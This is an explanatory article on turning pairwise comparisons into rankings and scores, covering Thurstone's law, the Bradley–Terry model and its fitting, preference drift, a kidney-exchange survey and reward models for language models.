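# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons, and how comparison data goes out of date

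## What a pairwise comparison records

A pairwise comparison records which of two things one judge considered better. Researchers collect thousands or millions of these judgments and use them to compute rankings, or rules for scoring things nobody has compared. Psychologists worked out the theory in the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Chess federations rate players with a version of the method that uses the result of a game in place of a judgment. Public leaderboards rank AI models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. Online services use comparisons to choose what to recommend. Ethics researchers use them in surveys on moral questions, such as who should get a scarce organ. AI developers train language models on them so that the models give more of the answers people like. In most of these uses, the comparisons accumulate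 over months or years, and people's preferences may change in the meantime.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online workers to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. One patient might be 30 years old, with one alcoholic drink per month before diagnosis and no other major health problems. The other might be 70, with the same drinking habits and a skin cancer in remission. The researchers created eight patients by combining two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. Each participant compared all 28 possible pairs, which gave 8,092 answers.

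A complete record of one of those answers would include the two patients, the choice, the person who made it, the situation and the date. The situation is anything else that could sway the choice, such as the wording of the instructions or the patients' positions on the screen. (Half the participants saw every pair in reverse order, to keep position from biasing the totals.) Researchers often discard the date. Freedman and colleagues mention in a footnote that they ran all their experiments between fall 2016 and summer 2017, but they don't use dates in their calculations.

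Datasets for training language models often record even less. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar describe the typical one as a list of triplets, each containing a context (say, a user's question), the response that won and the response that lost. A triplet doesn't include who chose or when. Some datasets include more. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for the better one. With *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), LMSYS, the research organisation behind the site, published 33,000 conversations, each with the names of both models, the full text, the vote, an anonymous user ID and a timestamp. A later log of about 1.8 million votes also has a voter ID and a time for each vote, which let Chen, Zheng and Zhu follow the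 same voters over months in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, collected in two waves, one in April and May 2025 and one in September and October, so knowing a comparison's wave is enough to date it to within a month.

An item is anything that people compare, such as a patient profile, a chess player, an AI model or one of its answers. The judge is the person who makes the comparison, and a program that does this is an AI judge. A ranking puts items in order from best to worst. A score is a number that a method assigns to an item, with higher numbers for better items. Scores can also show how far apart items are, which a ranking doesn't show. The kidney survey produced scores for eight patients, but those scores don't help with a patient aged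 45. Scoring that patient requires a utility function, a rule that gives a score to every possible item, including those nobody has compared. It must score item x at least as high as item y exactly when the judge finds x at least as good as y.

### Better, and by how much

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. They provide ordinal information, about which item is better, but not cardinal information, about how much better it is. The difference matters in trade-offs. In another of the paper's examples, someone must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Everyone agrees on the order of the three outcomes, but that order alone doesn't determine which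 action is better. A slight preference for the good result over the mediocre one favors the safe action, while a strong preference may justify the risk.

A single comparison records which item the judge preferred, but not by how much. Repeated comparisons of the same pair can also indicate how far apart the items are, provided the judge is not perfectly consistent. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions gives different answers. He supposed that each specimen's apparent excellence fluctuates around a most common value, and that whichever looks better at the moment of comparison wins. If the two most common values are far apart, one specimen wins nearly every time because the fluctuations almost never reverse the order, while if they are close together, the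 wins split almost evenly.

The share of wins therefore measures the distance between two specimens. Thurstone defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A specimen that wins 84 percent of the time stands one standard deviation of the fluctuating difference above its rival, and a specimen that wins 98 percent of the time stands two above. If a judge never wavered, the better specimen would win every time, and the results would not show how far apart the two were. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Thurstone suggested taking one specimen as the origin and the size of its own fluctuations as the unit.

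Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal case for the law as a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Few people have the patience for this, so the usual substitute is to ask many people to judge each pair once. Thurstone accepted this for practical purposes so long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about the specimens. In the kidney survey, each participant saw each pair once, so a 60–40 result could mean that everyone wavered or that two groups firmly disagreed.

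Choice frequencies can mislead about distances for other reasons too. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone works through a case in which judges prefer specimen B to A and specimen C to B equally often, 71 percent of the time, although one gap is only two-thirds the size of the other. The frequencies match because the specimens differ in how much their apparent quality fluctuates. Lopsided pairs cause a more practical difficulty. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts an answer that merely removes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everybody would pick the better answer in both cases, so the frequencies match even though the second improvement matters far more. And in the datasets used to train language models, most pairs of answers are compared only once, so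 they have no choice frequency to measure.

Freedman and colleagues warned that although their highest-ranked patient scored more than four times as high as the next, saving that patient was not therefore four times as important. They used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave a kidney to the same number of people. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, each type of patient in the simulation got a kidney about as often as before, so the ranking was nearly all they needed for breaking ties.

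Researchers can also ask judges how strongly they prefer one answer. Judges for Anthropic's early Claude models marked each comparison on an eight-point scale running from one answer being far better to the other being far better. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone in the field still reduces such ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Kaufmann and colleagues use the time a judge takes, since quick answers often go with strong preferences, but they compare times only within groups, such as one judge's own answers, because some people are slower than others. Whitfill and Slocum asked five judges what they would pay to get the better of two answers, for more than 25,000 pairs, and the judges reported that this made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56 percent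 less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the second model's training data included no amounts.

### Why people compare instead of rating

Judges are asked to compare items rather than mark each one out of ten because choosing can be easier. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model. A reader can choose between them even though there is no correct poem to check them against and it is hard to say what mark either deserves.

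To give a score, a judge has to remember a standard, and standards differ between people and shift within one person. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that rating scales can vary substantially even after careful training. In one set of image-quality experiments, researchers tested each kind of distortion (compression, noise, blur) in a separate session to make the task easier, and each session produced a different quality scale. A whole scale can also drift over longer periods. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply with no matching rise in quality, so the same score came to mean less.

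Comparison avoids much of this because each item serves as the standard for the other. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as somewhat better than usual, so most of the mood's effect cancels out when the two are compared. But he also noted that a strikingly fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the gap. He expected this to matter less for complex things like handwriting than for weights or shades of grey.

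Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, asked people for both numbers and comparisons in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers (such as the distance between two cities) or to pick which of two questions had the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the errors in both sets of comparisons.

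| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
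| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People who compared items did better in every row and finished sooner. But five of the seven tasks had correct answers, unlike matters of taste. For the other two, the taglines and the search results, "error" can only mean disagreement between participants, and the advantage shrinks to two and five points. One comparison gives a single bit, while a number between 0 and 100 can give much more, so Shah and colleagues concluded that comparing is better only where its errors are rare enough to make up for the difference.

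AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five AI judges' comparisons agreed with human ratings of emotional response 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than the judges' direct scores did.

### What comparisons cost

A set of n items makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, while the number of ratings grows only in proportion to it. Eight patients make 28 pairs, the ten paintings in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) make 45, and the 129 AI models in the log that Chen and colleagues studied make 8,256. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, describes comparing every pair as unwieldy with as few as four versions. In larger projects, judges therefore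 see only some of the pairs, and a statistical model has to estimate the results for the rest.

A comparison also doesn't record whether either answer is good, and collecting more comparisons will not fix this. The gesture study notes that "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'." The winner may be the less useless of two useless answers, and scores computed from comparisons have the same limitation. LMArena (2025), formerly Chatbot Arena, explains that only the differences between its scores are meaningful. It sets the level of the scores by fixing one older model at 1,114 points, and adding 500 points to every model's score would not change what they mean.

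Voters on the site can choose either model, a tie, or "both are bad". A vote for "both are bad" is a small absolute rating within a comparison. Absolute and relative judgments do not always change together. Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected both answers increasingly often for pairs of unchanged models, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining wins stayed flat.

### The assumption that the date does not matter

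Standard methods for turning comparisons into scores assume stationarity, which means that the probability of each answer to a comparison does not depend on when someone asks. They need this assumption because they pool all the answers about a pair and estimate one fixed probability from them. If judges prefer A to B 90 percent of the time in one year and 10 percent of the time in the next, equal numbers of answers from the two years add up to an even split. The method will then score A and B as equal, although judges strongly preferred A in the first year and B in the second. Thurstone's distances depend on the same assumption. He assumed that the impressions fluctuate around a fixed average, and if that average moves, the change gets mixed up with the fluctuations and distorts the distance.

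Preference drift is a lasting change in what a judge or a population prefers, as opposed to random variation. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lists new information, changes in who is answering and social influence among the causes of drift. It points out that the usual ways of training language models on comparisons treat changed preferences as noise and give an outdated answer as much weight as a fresh one. The paper's method starts by adding the time of the choice to each triplet of prompt, winner and loser.

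Survey researchers similarly assume that each participant would give the same answers later, other things being equal. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys of moral preferences typically question each person only once. Asking once is reasonable if the assumption holds, but researchers cannot check the assumption that way.

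## How comparisons become scores

Suppose judges compare three items, A, B and C, in pairs, ten times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 8 times. The order is clearly A, B, C, but giving each item a score requires a model. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one item beating another equal the difference between their scores. (Seven wins and three losses give odds of 7/3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 7/3.) The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate players in chess tournaments. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them.

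### From noisy impressions to a formula

One way to derive the model is to assume, as Thurstone did, that each impression of an item is its fixed score plus random noise. The probability that A beats B is then the probability that B's noise minus A's noise is smaller than A's score minus B's score. This is 50 percent when the scores are equal and both items have the same kind of noise, and it rises towards 100 percent along an S-shaped curve as A's lead in score grows. The exact curve depends on how the noise is distributed.

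Thurstone's bell curve is the normal distribution. The difference of two normally distributed quantities is also normal, which gives his formula:

score of A − score of B = x · √(σA² + σB² − 2r·σA·σB)

Here x is the number of standard deviations that matches A's share of wins (0.52 for 70 percent), σA and σB are the sizes of the two items' fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference in noise. If this standard deviation varies from pair to pair, pairs with different gaps can have the same share of wins, as in Thurstone's example of two pairs that both split 71 to 29. Researchers seldom have enough data to estimate all these quantities, so they usually assume that every item fluctuates equally and independently, which makes the gap a constant multiple of x.

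The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different distribution, the Gumbel, which is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below a value x is exp(−e^(−x)). It helps to define an item's strength as e raised to the power of its score, and to write a and b for the strengths of A and B. A's impression then falls below x with probability exp(−a·e^(−x)), and B's with probability exp(−b·e^(−x)). To find how often A wins, take each value x that A's impression could have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's impression is lower, and add up the results. The product is

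a·e^(−x) · exp(−(a + b)·e^(−x)),

which is a/(a + b) times the density of a Gumbel impression with strength a + b. Any density adds up to one, so what remains is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

The odds are a to b, and their logarithm is the difference of the scores.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces a psychological explanation for each kind of noise to a 1967 paper. An impression is approximately normal if it is the average of many small stimuli, and typically follows a Gumbel distribution if it is the strongest of them. It is hard to say which explanation is right for a judge reading two poems, but the choice matters little. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 85.3 percent of the time under normal noise and 84.5 percent under Gumbel noise.

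The Gumbel figure is also easy to work out by hand, because odds multiply in the Bradley–Terry model, and 7/3 times 7/3 is about 5.4 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen ways to derive the same formula, several of which have nothing to do with psychology. For example, if two teams score goals at random at average rates a and b, and the first goal decides the match, the team with rate a wins with probability a/(a + b).

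### Finding the scores that fit

In the example, A beat C only 80 percent of the time, not 84.5 percent, so no set of scores reproduces all three results exactly. The standard solution is maximum likelihood. For any proposed scores, the model gives a probability for each comparison's result, and multiplying them together gives the likelihood of the whole dataset:

P(A beats B)⁷ · P(B beats A)³ · P(B beats C)⁷ · P(C beats B)³ · P(A beats C)⁸ · P(C beats A)²

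The best-fitting scores make this product as large as possible. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect the product, so a comparison from five years ago counts exactly as much as one from yesterday. This is where the calculation assumes stationarity.

Calculus shows that at the best-fitting scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. Because these totals are symmetrical, B's score can be 0, with A's at s and C's at −s. A's expected wins are then 10/(1 + e^(−s)) against B and 10/(1 + e^(−2s)) against C, which add up to 15 when s is about 0.76. The fitted scores are +0.76, 0 and −0.76. They give A a 68 percent chance of beating B, B a 68 percent chance of beating C, and A an 82 percent chance of beating C. In the judges' comparisons, the rates were 70, 70 and 80 percent. The thirty results are about 35 times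 as likely under these scores as under equal scores.

With more items and uneven numbers of comparisons, the condition has no neat solution, so Zermelo solved it by repeated approximation. Start with any strengths, such as 1 for every item, and update each one like this:

new strength of A = (A's total wins) / (comparisons with B / (a + b) + comparisons with C / (a + c))

In the first round, A's strength becomes 15/(5 + 5) = 1.5, B's stays at 1 and C's drops to 0.5. The next round uses these new values on the right-hand side. Over the first four rounds, A's strength relative to B's is 1.50, 1.78, 1.94 and 2.03. It converges to 2.13, whose logarithm is 0.76.

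A later derivation shows most clearly why it works. The logarithm of the likelihood contains terms like −ln(a + b), which tie the items' scores together and make it hard to maximize. Each term's curve lies above its tangent lines. If you replace each curve with its tangent at the current estimate, the function splits into a separate part for each item, and maximizing each part gives exactly Zermelo's formula. The simplified function equals the true one at the current estimate and is never above it, so any step that raises the simplified function raises the true one at least as much. Statisticians call this approach minorization–maximization. Provided the scores are finite, the likelihood has a single peak, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a lower one.

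Zermelo's method can be slow, though. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the same condition so that each item's wins are weighted by the strength of its opponents, then divided by a similar sum over its losses. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 rounds on average to reach a set accuracy, and Newman's took 12. On records of dominance among 15 captive wolves, Zermelo's took 2,410 rounds and Newman's took 145. Both methods arrive at the same scores, so the choice affects only computing time. Later work, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers, found that Newman's method needs to update items one at a time and can fail to converge if it updates them all at once.

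Researchers can also fit the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression with ordinary statistical software, which is roughly what the public leaderboard for AI models does. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes fitting 213,576 votes this way, with each vote weighted by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models. Without the weights, the pairs that the site showed most often would have the most influence on the scores. The error margins come from a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. A model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose margin lies entirely above its own, so models with overlapping margins may share a rank.

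### What the data leave open

Because the model uses only differences between scores, users have to fix the overall level by convention, as LMArena does with its reference model. Another option is to make the scores add up to zero. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that a player's strength equals the odds of beating an average player.

Even the difference between two items' scores can't be determined unless a chain of comparisons connects them. If European chess players only play each other, and Asian players do the same, the results can't show how the two groups compare. The two items don't have to be compared directly, which is why a chess federation can rate two players who have never met.

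A chain of comparisons still does not guarantee finite scores. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, raising its score would always make the data more likely, so the best-fitting score would be infinite. Similarly, if A and B sometimes beat each other but neither ever loses to C, the gap between C and the other two grows without limit. The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist, and are unique up to a shared constant, exactly when every possible split of the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other.

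Real data often break this rule. Newman had to remove 3 of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance to satisfy it. In *Rank Centrality* (2012), Negahban, Oh and Shah dropped four racing drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. Deleting the items that break the rule is a bit unsatisfying, particularly when they include the best item.

A gentler remedy is to add a little fictitious data. Newman gives every item two fictitious comparisons with an average item, one won and one lost. This is equivalent to assuming beforehand that an item's probability of beating the average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A and B are the only items and A has won all ten of their comparisons, plain maximum likelihood predicts that A will always win. With the fictitious comparisons added, A's predicted chance of beating B is 94 percent. The fictitious comparisons matter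 less as real ones accumulate, but they can substantially change the score of an item with few real comparisons.

### Cycles and stochastic transitivity

Now suppose that A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. Every item wins half of its comparisons. The fitted scores must reproduce those totals, so all three are equal, and the model predicts 50 percent for every pair. All three predictions are wrong, and more comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in the scores without correcting the predictions.

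This pattern can arise even when everyone is rational. Three judges who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB together produce exactly these proportions, which is a problem for rules that combine the answers of people who disagree.

The model fails here because it assumes stochastic transitivity, which adapts the rule "if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C" to judges whose choices sometimes vary. In the weak form, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. In the strong form, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any model that computes probabilities from score differences in this way, including Thurstone's with equal fluctuations, satisfies the strong form because the score gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and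 from B to C.

Data can satisfy the weak form and still break the strong one. Suppose that in the first example A instead beats B in all ten comparisons, B beats C in all ten, and A and C split theirs five to five. A, B and C still have 15, 10 and 5 wins, so their fitted scores don't change and the model still predicts 68, 68 and 82 percent. The judges' actual figures are 100, 100 and 50 percent. The ranking is reasonable but the predictions are badly off, which you can only detect by comparing them with the results for each pair.

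Hamilton and colleagues show that, once you know which pairs were compared and how often, the items' win totals contain all the information in the data that the Bradley–Terry model can use. Conversely, if only the win totals matter and each comparison is independent of the others given the scores, the model must be Bradley–Terry.

This simplicity becomes more restrictive as the number of items grows. Every pair has its own probability, but for n items the model has only n − 1 score differences to adjust. For the 129 AI models in the voting log, that is 128 numbers to describe 8,256 probabilities. When the assumption roughly holds, having so few numbers helps, because the model can predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. Fang and colleagues describe tests for strong stochastic transitivity and methods that estimate the table of probabilities under weaker assumptions. Those methods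 can represent cycles, but they generally need more data, and a table with cycles doesn't contain a single ranking.

### Ties and longer rankings

The basic model has no place for ties. The simplest fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as the Elo system for rating chess players does. A more careful version, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, gives ties their own probability. Newman writes it with a number ν that stands for the odds of a tie between two equally strong players:

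P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

A's probability of winning has the same denominator, with a as the numerator. The fitting procedure estimates ν along with the strengths. If ν is one half, two equal players tie a third of the time. If A is nine times as strong as B, A wins 69 percent of the time, B wins 8 percent, and they tie 23 percent. A tie is therefore evidence that two items are close in strength. Treating ties this way makes sense for chess, but less so for "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena, because the model represents only differences between answers and not how good they are overall.

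Sometimes a judge ranks several items at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge chooses an item as best with probability proportional to its strength, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining items. With the strengths from the first example (2.13, 1 and 0.47), A comes first with probability 2.13/3.60, or 59 percent. B then beats C with probability 68 percent, so the full order A, B, C has a probability of 40 percent. With only two items, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

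Plackett–Luce assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two items do not change when other items join the list. In a standard counterexample, a commuter chooses a car and a red bus equally often, and then the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, so if the two buses are equally popular, each option gets a third. In practice, the car would probably keep its half and the buses would split the rest. The same problem could arise when a judge ranks four answers from a language model and two of them are nearly identical.

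Researchers often break rankings into pairs and fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to them. A ranking of four answers makes six pairs, but all six come from one judgment by one person, so treating them as independent comparisons overstates the amount of evidence. Fitting the rankings directly avoids this and has become faster. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports that a Newman-style iteration converges roughly 5 to 400 times faster than the Zermelo-style one, depending on the data.

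### A random walk towards winners

Negahban and colleagues took a different approach to the same scores. Imagine a walker who stands on one of the items. At each step the walker picks another item at random from those compared with the current one, and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that the other item won. Otherwise the walker stays put. Since the walker tends to leave losers and move towards winners, strong items get more visits. An item's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run. (The full method adjusts the moves so that items with many opponents don't distort the result.)

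If the Bradley–Terry model is true and there is plenty of data, these fractions are proportional to the strengths. Suppose the walker spends time on A and B in proportion to a and b. Moves from A to B then happen at a rate proportional to a times b/(a + b), and moves from B to A at a rate proportional to b times a/(a + b). These rates are equal, so the proportions stay the same. In the three-item example, the walker spends 59 percent of the time on A, 27 percent on B and 13 percent on C. Dividing the maximum-likelihood strengths by their sum gives 59, 28 and 13 percent.

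In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Simply counting the share of comparisons each item won did worse, and its errors remained even with unlimited repetitions of each pair, because it ignores whether an item faced strong or weak opponents. For picking out the best few items from a long list, *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) gives the result in its title. ("Spectral" refers to the mathematics of the random walk, and "regularized MLE" is maximum likelihood with a penalty on extreme scores.)

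On small datasets the two approaches can disagree. Hamilton and colleagues work through a tournament in which five teams each play each other once. Team E loses to B, C and D but beats A, which wins all its other games. Bradley–Terry ranks E joint last because it has only one win. A walk of this kind ranks E third, because a single win over a top team brings the walk to E often. Most sports fans would side with Bradley–Terry, but with only one game per pair, neither ranking is very reliable.

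### Choosing which pairs to compare

Asking judges about every pair takes a lot of their time, so it matters which pairs they see. If the model already predicts that A beats B 98 percent of the time, another win for A adds little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.02 for a pair with a 98 percent favorite, so one comparison of the even pair gives about as much information as thirteen of the lopsided pair.

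Chatbot Arena used this idea by showing visitors more pairs of similar models. Chiang and colleagues also tested a rule that favors the pair whose uncertainty would fall most with one more vote. That reduction depends on how close the pair is and how many votes it already has. They simulated votes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the site's data. Estimating the win probabilities of all pairs to a given precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random choice. Estimating the scores themselves took 16,400 votes with the rule, only about 5 percent fewer than the 17,200 needed with random choice. These conditions were favorable because the simulated voters followed the model exactly.

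Comparing only items close together in the ranking would be a mistake, because the items would form a long chain, and the estimated gap between its two ends would be the sum of many small estimates, each with its own error. Negahban and colleagues show that their method's error depends on how well the comparisons link the items together, and they recommend choosing pairs that avoid bottlenecks. Random pairs do this well. To recover the scores of n items, their method needs slightly more than n log n random pairs, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 items, n log n is about 7,000, out of 499,500 possible pairs. With many fewer random pairs, no method could recover the scores, because some items would probably have no link to the rest.

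Choosing pairs according to earlier results also creates a statistical problem. Fang and colleagues point out that most of the theory assumes the choice of pairs does not depend on how good the items are. Chatbot Arena's weights partly address this because the site records the probability with which it showed each pair, but a chess federation has no such record of why two players met.

### The state of the theory in 2026

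In a September 2026 review, Fang and colleagues describe a nearly complete theory for randomly chosen pairs. Statisticians have proved that with either maximum likelihood or Rank Centrality, the errors in all the scores shrink toward zero as the number of items grows, even when judges compare barely enough pairs to keep the items connected. With slightly more pairs, the errors follow a bell curve, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. There are also methods for putting error margins on an item's rank, which is harder because a rank depends on all the scores.

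These results assume that the model is true, the scores are fixed, and comparisons are spread fairly evenly. The review describes a general theory for uneven patterns as a fundamental open problem. In professional tennis, for example, players mostly meet others of their own generation, so a player from the 1970s is connected to a current one only through a chain of overlapping careers. The review measures how well comparisons connect the items, using a number that is near zero when the items almost fall into separate groups. This number is 0.665 for a simulated dataset with 1,000 players and 16,481 random matches, and 0.053 for the tennis data, which has 1,103 players and 125,137 matches.

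## How scores are learned for things nobody has compared

The methods described so far give one score to each item in a list. They can't score items outside that list, such as the 45-year-old kidney patient or most of a language model's answers, because nearly every answer is new. To score a new item, a method needs features, such as age, that the item shares with items people have compared.

The simplest utility function is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Bradley–Terry log-odds are differences of scores, so with two features

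log-odds of A over B = w₁ · (difference in feature 1) + w₂ · (difference in feature 2)

Suppose judges choose a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 70-year-old 92 percent of the time. The log-odds are about 2.4 and the patients are 40 years apart, so each year of age lowers a patient's score by 0.06. Suppose they also choose a non-drinker over someone who has five drinks a day 88 percent of the time. The log-odds here are about 2.0, so each daily drink lowers the score by 0.4.

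The function can predict how judges would choose between two patients nobody has compared, such as a 45-year-old who has three drinks a day and a 60-year-old who doesn't drink. Being 15 years younger adds 0.9 to the first patient's log-odds of being chosen, and the three drinks subtract 1.2. The log-odds are therefore −0.3, so the function predicts that judges will choose the younger patient 43 percent of the time. Under these weights, an extra drink a day lowers a patient's score about as much as being seven years older.

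Real comparisons never fit this neatly, so researchers estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, as they do with separate scores. The number of weights stays at two however many patients there are. But the example relies on an assumption about how the effect of age is spread over the years, which can't be tested with this data. The survey includes only two ages, so the comparisons show only the total effect of the 40 years between them. If judges cared only about whether a patient was over 65, the function would fit the survey just as well, but its prediction for the 45-year-old would be wrong, because judges would actually choose that patient 23 percent of the time.

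### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

The weights in this example are close to the ones in the kidney survey. To decide which features to include, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 other people to name four attributes that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. People named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health behavior, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. The instructions used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The next attribute, having dependents, was named only 18 times as something to consider, so the researchers used only the first three.

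They then fitted two models to the 8,092 comparisons, one with a separate score for each of the eight patients and one with a weight for each of the three features. The table gives the results as strengths, with the top patient's strength set to 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Strength, fitted separately | Strength, from three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
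| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper seems to print the last column in the wrong row order. The numbers fit a linear model only if you match them to the patients' ID numbers, as here.)

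Taking logarithms gives the weights. Being 70 instead of 30 lowers a patient's score by 2.42, heavy drinking lowers it by 2.03, and skin cancer in remission lowers it by 1.23. These three weights reproduce the order of all eight patients, but not the exact gaps between their scores. According to the separate scores, a healthy patient beats an identical patient with cancer 81 percent of the time if both are young light drinkers, and 74 percent of the time if both are young heavy drinkers. The linear function predicts 77 percent in both cases. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), an undergraduate thesis on the same survey, suggests adding terms for combinations of features, which could capture this difference.

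In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets often tie. Freedman and colleagues ran the search twice, first to find the largest possible number of transplants, and then to find the plan with the highest total strength score among those that reached that number. They used the scores only to break ties because the survey never asked anyone to choose between, for example, two patients of one type and three of another.

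The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, using the separately fitted strengths as weights. About 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the weights. Every type of patient had about the same chance without the weights, but with them the most preferred type found a match nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. So a rule that only breaks ties can make a large difference to who gets a kidney. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange.

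A single utility function also breaks the same tie the same way every time, even though some participants would have chosen differently. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) instead estimated the distribution of weights across the surveyed population. Each time a new pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew new weights from that distribution and used them to choose a recipient for that pair's donor. On average, the recipients chosen this way ranked higher in the sampled preferences than those chosen with the single function. Some improvement was to be expected, because the algorithm chose matches according to those same sampled preferences.

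### Reward models

Nobody can list the features that make one poem better than another, let alone give each a weight, so a reward model has to learn both the features and their weights. The model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and produces one number.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design. Developers start with a language model that already gives reasonable answers and add a layer that turns its internal numbers into a score. This last layer is a linear utility function, except that the network computes the features from the text. For each comparison, the training program calculates

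loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here σ(x) is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), not Thurstone's symbol for the size of a fluctuation. The expression after the logarithm is therefore the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the judge made. The losses add up to the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so minimizing the total is maximum likelihood again.

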